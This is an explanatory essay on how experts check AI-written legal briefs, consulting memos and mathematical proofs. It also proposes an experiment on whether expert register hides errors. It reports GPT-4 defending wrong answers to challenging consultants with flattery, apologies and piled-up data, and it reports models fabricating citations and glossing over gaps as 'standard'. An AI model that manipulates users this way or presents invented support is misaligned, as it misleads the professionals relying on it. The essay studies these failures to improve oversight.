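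GPT-4o's marks show that a marking scheme doesn't guarantee careful marking. GPT-4o had to give a separate mark for legal provisions and had the correct analysis for comparison, yet it gave every ruling 28 out of 30. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's, except in Bielik's case. Its totals for the rulings were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. But a human reviewer who lacks the knowledge or time to check each point could also fill in every box on a form while judging by overall impression.

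### Fabricated citations in court filings

Lawyers' best-known failures to check AI work are court filings citing nonexistent cases. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-fabricated material. The list had 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the AI company Vaquill. It therefore grew by about five cases a day, though some of the new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

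The list can't show how often lawyers catch fabricated citations. Some of the filings came from people without a lawyer. More importantly, a filing gets onto the list only if its author missed the fabrication and someone in court noticed it. A lawyer who deletes a fake citation before filing leaves no trace, and neither does a fake that nobody notices. For lawyers, the number of listed cases is roughly:

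listed cases = drafts with fake citations × share that lawyers miss × share that courts notice

The number of cases on the list doesn't show how often lawyers catch fake citations. Suppose that AI puts fake citations in 10,000 drafts. The list will have 1,000 cases if lawyers miss 10% of them and courts notice all of those, but also if lawyers miss 50% and courts notice a fifth of those. The list's growth is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check it less, or that courts have become more suspicious.

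A brief with fabricated citations can also contain a sound argument. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite fabricated citations because they were right on the merits. In the Polish rulings, by contrast, many of the cited provisions were real but didn't support the reasoning, and a count of fabricated citations misses most errors of that kind.

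Citations are among the most formulaic parts of legal language. They usually give the parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year, and a model can reproduce this format whether or not the case exists. Some fabricated opinions name real judges as their authors, and Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that this could harm the judges' reputations. As with the invented references shown to the NASA experts, the wording seldom reveals the fabrication, so a lawyer who doesn't know the relevant cases has to look the citation up.

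### A brief that passed through two law firms

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in a federal court in California, shows how fabricated citations can get past several lawyers. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as a special master to handle disputes over evidence, and his order describes what happened. A lawyer at one of the two firms representing the plaintiff used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to lawyers at the other firm, who used the material in the brief. They didn't know he had used AI and didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

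About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. When Wilner asked about two citations he couldn't find, the lawyers sent a new version that removed those two but kept other AI errors. Some physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation similarly edited a faulty draft without fixing its dangerous error. Wilner eventually rejected the briefs and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

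The lawyers at the second firm received the outline from a colleague, so they had a reason to trust it apart from its wording. The legal language may have helped by giving them no cause for doubt, but they might have trusted a rough list of cases from the same colleague just as much. The case shows that a text's apparent author can matter when nobody labels it as AI-written, but not how much the legal language added to the lawyers' trust.

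Wilner's reaction may be better evidence about expert readers. He wrote that the cited authorities had left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" until he looked them up, and that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. So an experienced judge apparently noticed nothing wrong when he read the brief. He discovered the fabrications because he looked up the cases to learn more about them, which a busier or less interested judge might not have done.

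Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised legal software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may be more accurate. *Handling Hallucinations* also mentions a new court rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do part of this work, such as the automated reference checker Charlotin offers. But someone still has to read each case, because finding it in a database doesn't establish that it supports the argument.

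### Consultants who challenge the model

A professional who doubts an AI's answer may first question the model itself. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4 tended to defend its original answer, more intensely the harder the consultants pushed.

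According to MIT Sloan, 244 junior associates and consultants received interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company. They had to write the chief executive a memo recommending one brand for investment, and could use GPT-4 as they wished. Graders judged whether the recommendation was correct and how persuasive the memo was.

Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, while Walsh gives 72. Probably 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Walsh also attributes 4,339 prompts to the 72, or about 60 each. An average of about 18, from all 244 people, is more plausible. Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts, fewer than two for each of the 72 consultants. The findings about how GPT-4 defended its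 answers therefore seem to come from a small part of the conversations.

According to State of AI, the researchers distinguished three kinds of challenge: checking facts, exposing inconsistencies, and pushing back with alternatives. They identified 14 tactics in GPT-4's responses and grouped them under Aristotle's three types of persuasion:

- **Credibility (ethos):** GPT-4 apologised, showed its calculations, or corrected a detail while keeping its conclusion.
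- **Logic (logos):** It added figures, tables and comparisons, often without being asked.
- **Emotion (pathos):** It praised the consultants' judgement, wrote about what "we" could do, and mirrored their language.

When a consultant first challenged an answer, GPT-4 typically gave more data to support it. If the consultant persisted, it also apologized, flattered them and assured them that it was making an effort. After further questions, it used a wider mix of these responses.

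The researchers treat convergence as a form of persuasion, but a response can mirror a consultant's language without persuading her. To show that mirroring had an effect, they would have to compare how often consultants accepted answers with and without it. The mirroring also may not have been a reaction to being challenged, since Blevins found that ChatGPT adapted to users' wording about as much at the start of ordinary conversations as later on.

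### Whether the consultants decided worse

Walsh doesn't report whether GPT-4's defences made the consultants' final recommendations worse. Some consultants worked in constant exchange with GPT-4 and asked it to check its own answers, and Fortune (2026) reports that its confident justifications sometimes convinced them of wrong ones. Those who kept control of the analysis and judged GPT-4's contributions themselves were the most accurate. But the consultants chose how to work, so the better analysts may simply have been more likely to keep control.

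There is stronger evidence that access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy on this kind of task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger experiment behind these studies, which randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to work with or without GPT-4. The researchers designed one task, a business case, so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI answered it correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, one of which also received an introduction to writing prompts.

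Wrong answers were therefore about two to two and a half times as common with GPT-4. But this comparison includes consultants who accepted GPT-4's first answer without challenging it, so it can't show how much of the harm came from GPT-4's responses to challenges. A better test would randomly give consultants who challenge an answer either GPT-4's usual defence or a short, neutral restatement of the answer, then compare their final recommendations.

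Business Data Solutions reports that the consultants with GPT-4 also wrote more coherent answers, even when those answers were wrong. The graders could see this because they scored correctness separately, as the Polish examiners did. A manager who judged each memo by how well it read might have preferred some of the wrong ones. But the graders had a correct answer to compare each recommendation with, which a manager usually wouldn't have.

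Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, doubts that the business case had a correct answer. More than four in five of the consultants working without AI independently chose the brand that the researchers considered correct, which partly answers this objection. Downes's other objections are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Downes argues that it responded much as people do when asked to validate an answer. A consultant who asks for justification should expect to get more figures.

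A justification, like good vocabulary, is evidence that an answer is right only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the model defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A defence then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only about 1.06. If the model concedes instead, the odds halve, because it concedes on 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The expert can still learn from the content of a defence by checking the new figures against the original data, but each additional table gives her more to check.

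Models can also defer to users too easily. In the experiments on sycophancy described earlier, they generally deferred more to users who claimed to be experts in the field. GPT-4 persisted when the consultants objected, but this doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the model, the task and the way users objected were all different. Either tendency makes it risky to treat a model's reaction to an objection as a second opinion.

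Walsh recommends that companies use other AI systems as "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. GPT-4o's marking of the Polish exam is a reason for caution, because a judge agent that was as lenient would approve fluent errors. Walsh also suggests prompting models for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives. This would remove some of the flattery, but academic prose might make a wrong answer seem more authoritative to a professional.

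Walsh also recommends checking facts outside the conversation. Skills4Good AI illustrates this with an invented lawyer who suspects that a case doesn't support her argument. When she asks the AI to check again, it defends its reading and adds three more authorities. She then reads the decision and finds that it applies only to consumer contracts, while her case involves a commercial one. Reading the decision takes longer than asking the AI again, but unlike the AI's answers, the text doesn't change when she objects.

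## Mathematicians judging AI-written proofs

Mathematicians are unusually well placed to catch an AI's errors, because a proof should contain everything a specialist needs to check it, apart from the published results it cites. But when mathematicians tested AI systems on their own unpublished research in 2026, they found the proofs harder to check than they had expected.

The test, called First Proof, began on 5 February, when eleven mathematicians published ten research questions. Most were lemmas, minor theorems that serve as steps towards larger ones. Each question had a solution of roughly five pages or less that had never been on the internet (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). The team posted encrypted solutions and revealed them about a week later.

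The team also tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Its prompts asked for a mathematician's register by requesting "the standards of rigor and scholarship that prevail in the mathematical literature". The models wrote confident proofs for every problem, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

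### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, just as the solutions came out. An unreleased model had produced the attempts with limited human supervision. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that staff sometimes suggested strategies, asked for clearer explanations after feedback from experts, and chose the best of several attempts. They also used ChatGPT to help with verification, formatting and style.

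OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially thought six of the ten proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians pointed out possible holes in at least one of the six almost immediately, and by 20 February OpenAI had concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. The other five still appeared correct in mid-March, as Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Experts therefore overturned the mistaken verdict within six days, but there seems to be no record of how many hours they spent reading.

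*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Chervonyi et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's AI agent for mathematical research, solved six of the ten FirstProof problems, in the view of most of the experts who assessed them. The experts disagreed only about problem 8, where five of seven accepted the proof and the other two wanted more detail, according to InfoQ (2026). Aletheia offered no solution to the other four problems.

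The fact that Aletheia answered a problem was therefore better evidence of correctness than the style of its answer. For every problem it answered, most experts accepted a proof, compared with five out of ten for OpenAI's model. But *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one of the two versions of Aletheia's answer to problem 7 as containing a "highly concealed, fatal error".

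### A proof with an impossible step

The team's own tests produced a flawed proof that is fairly easy to follow. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, had asked about surfaces made of flat faces, with four faces meeting at every corner. The surfaces sit in four-dimensional space and satisfy a geometric condition called "Lagrangian". He wanted to know whether one can always smooth the corners and edges without violating the condition.

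The AI correctly showed how to smooth the surface near any single corner. To combine these local changes into one smooth surface, it then chose a region around each corner and a region around each edge, and asserted that the two kinds of region could be kept from overlapping.

The AI assumed that the regions around edges and corners did not overlap, which is impossible. Each edge of a cardboard box, for example, runs from one corner to another, so any region around the whole edge includes some of the area around both corners. Where the regions overlap, the smoothing for the edge and the smoothing for the corner have to agree. The assumption let the AI avoid the long calculations needed to make them agree.

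Abouzaid first suspected a gap because the proof included no discussion of whether the different choices were compatible, and he then located the error "after a careful reading". He had written the question and knew where the difficulty lay, unlike most readers of a new proof. Abouzaid notes that the errors can be repaired, so the proof's conclusion was right and a reader who checked only the final answer would have missed them.

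In another test, the AI made an equally basic error. A lemma in its proof implied that if a transformation moves every point of a space, a certain number associated with the transformation must be zero. Shmuel Weinberger, who had set the problem, refuted this with the example of sliding an infinite straight line along itself, which moves every point but gives −1.

### Knowing the words

Abouzaid told Howlett that the first round had taught the team how hard it can be to check AI proofs. He was tempted to conclude that no human "who would know what all these words mean" could have made such mistakes. For example, the AI used the terms "edge", "vertex" and "neighbourhood" fluently when it made the error about the overlapping regions. Students who have learned what mathematicians mean by these terms can see that the regions must overlap.

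A person's skilled use of a field's terms is usually good evidence that they understand it, as it was for Collins among the physicists. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said.

An AI's use of expert language could make errors in its proofs harder to find because experts don't check every line equally closely. A referee who reads a colleague's proof can concentrate on the difficult steps and assume that the author got the basics right. A referee who reads an AI's proof the same way may miss a basic mistake in a routine step, but the mistake should be easy to recognise once someone looks at that step.

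Certain professional phrases can also discourage checking. When mathematicians call a result "standard", they mean that specialists know it and don't need a proof. In the team's tests, ChatGPT's best attempt at problem 2 relied on what it called a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Paul Nelson, who had set the problem, found that the condition it claimed can never hold. In plain language, the AI would have had to write something like "we assume this without proof", which would have given readers a much clearer reason to check.

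Experts may also assume that gaps in a proof can be filled. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread about AI-written proofs, the mathematician Emily Riehl argues that human proofs are more reliable than their text alone suggests, because readers can often supply a missing argument and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake. Readers who give AI proofs the same benefit of the doubt may accept a gap that nobody knows how to fill.

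The mathematicians did find these errors, but it took time. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some first-round solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Abouzaid and Tao are experienced readers, but their remarks don't come from a controlled comparison. Nobody gave mathematicians the same flawed proofs in clumsier language, so it is unknown whether the fluent terminology delayed them. The proofs may have been slow to check because they were long and difficult.

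### The second round

The team ran the second round itself in late May and June 2026, with ten new problems and stricter rules. It tested only systems based on publicly available models, which excluded the laboratories' strongest unreleased models. Three of the four systems were "harnesses", programs that call existing models repeatedly and check their answers. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

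Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) modelled the grading in *First Proof Second Batch* on journal peer review. They recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each problem, and brought them together at Harvard for two days. Random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, hid which system had written each proof. Two or three referees read each proof, and each referee judged about three proofs on average. An editorial board then used their reports to reach a verdict.

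A proof that needed only minor revisions counted as a success. If it contained an error, the referees had to be confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. The table shows the verdicts on the 39 proofs.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (mainly ETH Zurich) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
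| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six of the ten problems. It gave no answer to one of the others because of a technical fault.

The organisers told referees to give the most weight to correctness and to comment separately on novelty, exposition and citations. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly written. Like the examiners in Poland who marked AI-written rulings, the referees had to judge substance separately from style.

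The referees seem to have done well at judging the mathematics separately from the writing. One proof for problem 8 was "generally lucid and readable", but all its referees wanted to reject it because it lacked the most crucial step. For problem 7, one referee ranked a proof "least like a mathematician" of the four, but it passed because its argument was right. A proof for problem 6 received the top verdict although one of its referees thought it was "not well written".

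The referees also dealt with an error that resembles the Moses illusion. Problem 5 was about whether a random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT's proof needed a property to hold from every starting point, but cited a result that guarantees it only from *almost* every starting point. In mathematics, "almost every" has a precise meaning that allows exceptions, and here the exceptions were the main difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

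This is some of the best evidence that specialists can catch a nearly correct statement in their own technical language. It doesn't measure how often they do, because the referees' verdicts were also the standard of correctness. If every referee missed an error, the proof counted as correct. They also had reason to be unusually alert, since they had come to Harvard to look for mistakes and knew that AI had written the proofs.

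Several of the AI solutions to problem 2 borrowed phrasing, terminology and even labels, without proper credit, from a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited other papers but not his. Closely imitating an expert's language didn't prevent criticism here, but his complaint was about credit, and the proof was correct.

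The referees' reports also suggest where experts should look for errors. The AI proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes with a vague appeal to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the claimed result. One proof for problem 4 relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and that theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contained no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. Errors can also be in the routine parts, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that models sometimes bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

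### Proofs that a computer checks

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced AI solutions to ten major open problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic structures determine the groups they come from. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an internal model found the arguments and later translated the results into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

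In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow by exact rules from definitions, axioms or statements already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel doesn't check style, so it would reject the lucid proof with the missing step as readily as a clumsy one. It would also reject an appeal to "standard arguments" unless the arguments were supplied. The kernel can have bugs, but they have nothing to do with how persuasive a proof sounds. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, mentions one exploit that has since been fixed.

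Riehl proposed in 2025 that mathematicians should require this kind of checking for AI-written proofs, to protect the literature from plausible but wrong ones. She acknowledged that this was a higher standard than human-written proofs have to meet. Timothy Chow objected in the same thread that the requirement might encourage mathematicians to hide their use of AI, since admitting it could mean months of work in Lean. He mentioned two mathematicians who had struggled for days to prove in Lean a fact so simple that an ordinary paper wouldn't include a proof.

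That objection is weaker now because AI can do much of the translation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals. By October 2026, a system called Axiom Prover had proved 40 of them in Lean.

Most other professions have no equivalent. There are no agreed axioms from which a computer could derive whether a patient should take apixaban.

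### What people still have to read

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. It can't check whether that statement is the theorem the author had in mind, so someone still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

Division by zero is a simple example of how a statement's meaning in Lean can differ from the way a mathematician would usually read it. In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. Lean gives it the value 0 because this makes functions easier to work with. One can therefore prove in Lean that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0 by choosing *x* = 0. The proof is valid, but a mathematician who read the statement in the usual way would think it was false. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean proofs, lists such default values among the errors it found. It also examined a contribution with 21 theorems that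 Lean's kernel had accepted, none of which proved the main claim.

A definition or assumption can also contain what the proof is supposed to prove. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a long proof from quantum computing theory. In an early version, one equation was true only because of how the agents had defined its terms. A lemma that should have constructed an object instead assumed the object existed. Both were later repaired.

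Added axioms are easier to detect. An AI could make any theorem provable by adding an axiom, or leave a gap in the proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, along with any use of "sorry", so a reader only has to check that the list contains just the usual axioms. *Formal Conjectures* counts a solution only if it uses no forbidden axioms.

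Checking the meaning of a statement is harder, even for people who know both the mathematics and Lean. Researchers wrote and reviewed all 50 formal statements in the *Annals* dataset by hand. When they then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to check the statements, the models found translation errors in 11. In seven other cases, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. *Formal Conjectures* had merged 511 corrections to its 3,604 statements by October, or about one for every seven.

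A proof assistant's kernel ignores the names of definitions, but a mathematician who sees a familiar name may assume that the definition is correct. Researchers could test this by giving mathematicians the same faulty definitions with either familiar or neutral names and counting how many faults they catch.

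## An experiment that would isolate the effect of register

No published study yet seems to have given experts the same right and wrong answers in different registers and counted the errors they caught. A few recent experiments are similar enough to help in designing such a study.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested whether an AI influenced people's decisions more when it personalised its style, and compared people with more and less investment expertise. The less expert people moved further towards the AI's advice, but the study found no reliable evidence that personalised style affected the two groups differently. However, only 88 people counted as highly expert, 52 with personalised style and 36 without. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The study also measured movement towards the AI's advice, which is a mistake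 only when the advice is wrong.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) controlled content more strictly. In this experiment, 285 American adults read advice in the analytical style of an AI, the structured style of an expert or the informal style of an online community. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same across the three styles, and the researchers varied the stated source separately from the style. But the readers were members of the public, and they evaluated the advice instead of looking for mistakes.

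In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), an AI tried to correct people's financial misconceptions with answers at their own level of sophistication, at least three levels above it, or at least three levels below it. More sophisticated answers were better at correcting the misconceptions. This helped people because the AI was right, but sophisticated wording might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

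*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested expert readers, in this case programmers fixing code using error messages in different styles. The programmers found AI-written messages in a "pragmatic" style more useful and less authoritative than standard ones, but the results on how fast they fixed the code were inconclusive.

### Finding answers with known errors

A first experiment should stick to one profession, and medicine is a good choice because doctors have already checked suitable errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes two sets of AI-written medical answers. One is probably too hard. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet, but each agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. If an expert missed an error in this set, she might not have known the answer, or the official answer might be wrong.

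The other set has 55 questions about surgery, adapted from a textbook for medical students, so practising surgeons should know most of the answers. For each question, two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so both sides are in similar prose.

Two doctors reviewed all 2,383 sentences in these arguments. Both objected to 598, neither objected to 1,306, and they disagreed about the other 479. Researchers should remove the disputed sentences, because an expert who flagged one might be right but would be scored as raising a false alarm. They should also reduce each wrong answer to one decisive error, since an expert has more chances to reject an answer with several.

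Researchers who need more errors could adapt the method in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which planted errors in machine-learning papers. A model listed each paper's main claims and then changed the text so that one of them no longer held. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors this way, but only 632 remained after filters removed those that were too easy or that GPT-5 could find itself. Human reviewers checked a sample of 59 and judged 57 to be valid errors. People may not overlook the same errors as a model, so researchers should test the errors on a few experts first.

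Wrong answers also shouldn't be recognizable by their vocabulary. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) contains 212 pairs of right and deliberately false answers of about the same length. One false answer, about how the CRISPR tool edits genes, describes protein folding instead, and a biologist could suspect an error just from terms such as "chaperones", which belong to a different branch of biology. Another false answer, about a database command, is a better model for this experiment because it keeps the wording and layout of a correct answer and changes only what the command does.

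### Three versions of the same answer

Researchers would then write each answer in clinicians' language, in plain English, and in the language of another profession, such as law. The legal version would help show whether any formal, expert-sounding prose affects readers or only the register of their own profession does.

It is surprisingly hard to change the register and nothing else. The two apixaban answers in the opening example would fail as test materials, for four reasons:

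- The clinical version mentions the mechanical valve just before it recommends apixaban, which makes the contradiction easier to see. The plain version doesn't mention the valve.
- The clinical version has 18 words and the plain one has 28.
- "Stop warfarin" is an instruction, while "can stop warfarin" only gives permission.
- "No need for regular blood tests" is a broader claim than "no INR monitoring". It is also false for a second reason, because patients on apixaban still need regular tests of their kidney function.

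These versions are more comparable:

| Register | Answer |
|---|---|
| Clinical | In this patient with a mechanical mitral prosthesis and AF, discontinue warfarin and commence apixaban 5 mg bd, which affords equivalent thromboembolic prophylaxis without routine INR monitoring. |
| Plain | For this patient with a mechanical mitral valve and atrial fibrillation, stop warfarin and start apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, which prevents clots equally well without regular clotting tests. |
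| Legal | Where the patient has a mechanical mitral valve and atrial fibrillation, cease warfarin and commence apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, which affords equivalent protection against clots without recourse to regular clotting tests. |

Each version now mentions the valve, gives the same instruction and has between 27 and 32 words. The clinical version had to become a full sentence, so the experiment would not test the shorthand of medical notes. Shorthand is shorter, so its effect would be hard to separate from that of length.

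A model could do most of the rewriting. For *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in different styles to see whether AI reviewers would score them differently. They told it to keep every claim, number and citation, and about the same length. According to automated checks, the rewritten papers had almost the same meaning as the originals.

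Their instructions also prohibited changing technical terms, and one of their checks compared the vocabulary before and after. Neither would suit a plain version, which has to replace some of those terms. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) found that generic paraphrases of terms such as "NP-hard" can make a text easier to read but less precise. Experts therefore edited the simplified texts.

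Models may also correct the errors they are supposed to preserve. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write correct and incorrect answers to 500 medical exam questions in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's language, clinical notes and internet slang. The model corrected the wrong answers without saying so unless the instructions included an example of a preserved error.

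Automated checks may not reliably catch changes in meaning. Mishra and colleagues had two other models judge whether the rewritten wrong answers had kept their meaning. With the same strict cut-off, one judge rejected 120 of 300 answers and the other rejected 1. Clinicians who aren't taking part in the main experiment should therefore compare all three versions of every answer and reject any that adds, drops or changes a claim.

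Researchers should also check how confident each version sounds, which they can do by counting hedges such as "appears" and boosters such as "clearly". When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had AI reviewers score confident and hesitant versions of the same papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version of 40% of the papers and the hesitant version of 6%, although the research was the same. Other changes of style can also affect how confident a text sounds. The versions written to sound like a native English speaker had 2.3 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in those written to sound like a non-native speaker.

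All versions of an answer also need the same citations. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, citations that seemed to support a wrong answer affected physicians so much that a difference in citations could easily outweigh a difference in register.

### Reading and scoring

Each expert would read 24 answers in the same register, eight of them wrong. If researchers used 48 of the surgical questions, each expert would see half of them, and each question would appear with the right answer for some experts and the wrong answer for others. With 36 experts in each group, six could read each wrong answer and twelve could read each right one. Random assignment would make the groups similar in knowledge on average, and no group would get easier errors because each would read every wrong answer equally often.

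A third of the answers would be wrong, which is probably far more than experts see in practice and may make them unusually alert. A more realistic share would require much more of each expert's time. At three minutes per answer, 24 answers take a little over an hour. If only 5% were wrong, an expert would have to read 160 answers to encounter eight errors, which would take eight hours.

All groups should receive the same information about how often the AI is wrong, because this can change how people judge its answers. Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians partway through that the model was right on only about 20% of the questions. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of questions before the warning and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The questions differed before and after the warning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

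Experts would approve or flag each answer, rate their confidence and mark any sentence they thought was wrong. The proportion of wrong answers they flagged would be the hit rate, and the proportion of right answers they flagged would be the false alarm rate. These two rates would be used to calculate d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). The marked sentences would show whether experts had found the real error, since an expert can flag a wrong answer for a bad reason.

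Software would record how long experts spent on each answer and whether they opened the sources. This would test the third step of the hypothesis, that experts check matched text less carefully. Reading time is an imperfect measure, because experts may read familiar language faster without checking it less carefully.

### Planted errors in human peer review

To decide how many experts to recruit, researchers need a rough idea of how many errors experts normally catch and how much that number varies between experts. Medical journals have tested this by sending peer reviewers papers with planted errors.

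In the largest of these tests, the *BMJ* invited 607 reviewers to assess three clinical trial reports. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the trials had already been published, and the researchers removed the authors' names and added nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors (29% to 33%). *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what seems to be the same test and adds that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one major error.

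Smaller tests had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 test in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. In another, which *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results of an invented study failed to support its conclusions.

These reviewers missed most of the errors when no AI was involved, so a low detection rate in the register experiment would not by itself show that the register or the AI caused the misses.

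The low hit rates may partly reflect the task. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can reject the paper and has little reason to keep looking for the other eight. Experts should catch a larger share when each answer is short and contains one error. The summaries also don't report false alarms.

Other experiments have compared two versions of the same work, as the register experiment would. *Emerging trends in peer review* cites two in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results to ones with negative or mixed results, even though the methods were identical. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) that abstracts with the same scientific content get lower ratings when their English sounds non-native. This suggests that wording can influence how people judge research, but a rating doesn't show whether the rater caught an error.

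### How many experts are needed

Suppose experts catch 65% of errors in plain English and 50% in their own register. The number of judgments of wrong answers that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.50, this gives 7.85 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167.

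The formula assumes that all the judgments are independent, but eight judgments from one careful surgeon will tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if catching one error tells us nothing about whether the same expert will catch another, and 1 if each expert catches either all the errors or none. With eight wrong answers per expert and a correlation of 0.1, the sample must be larger by a factor of:

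1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

This brings the total to about 283 judgments, or 36 experts per group. The table shows how quickly the number grows if the effect is smaller.

| Hit rate falls from 65% to | Independent judgments needed per group | After multiplying by 1.7 | Experts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 | 283 | 36 |
| 55% | 373 | 634 | 80 |
| 60% | 1,468 | 2,495 | 312 |

The *BMJ* test suggests that a correlation of 0.1 is a reasonable assumption. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in one paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The standard deviation would have been about 1.4 if all the reviewers had been equally good and all the errors equally hard to find. The extra variation implies a correlation of about 0.12, which would raise the number of experts per group from 36 to 39.

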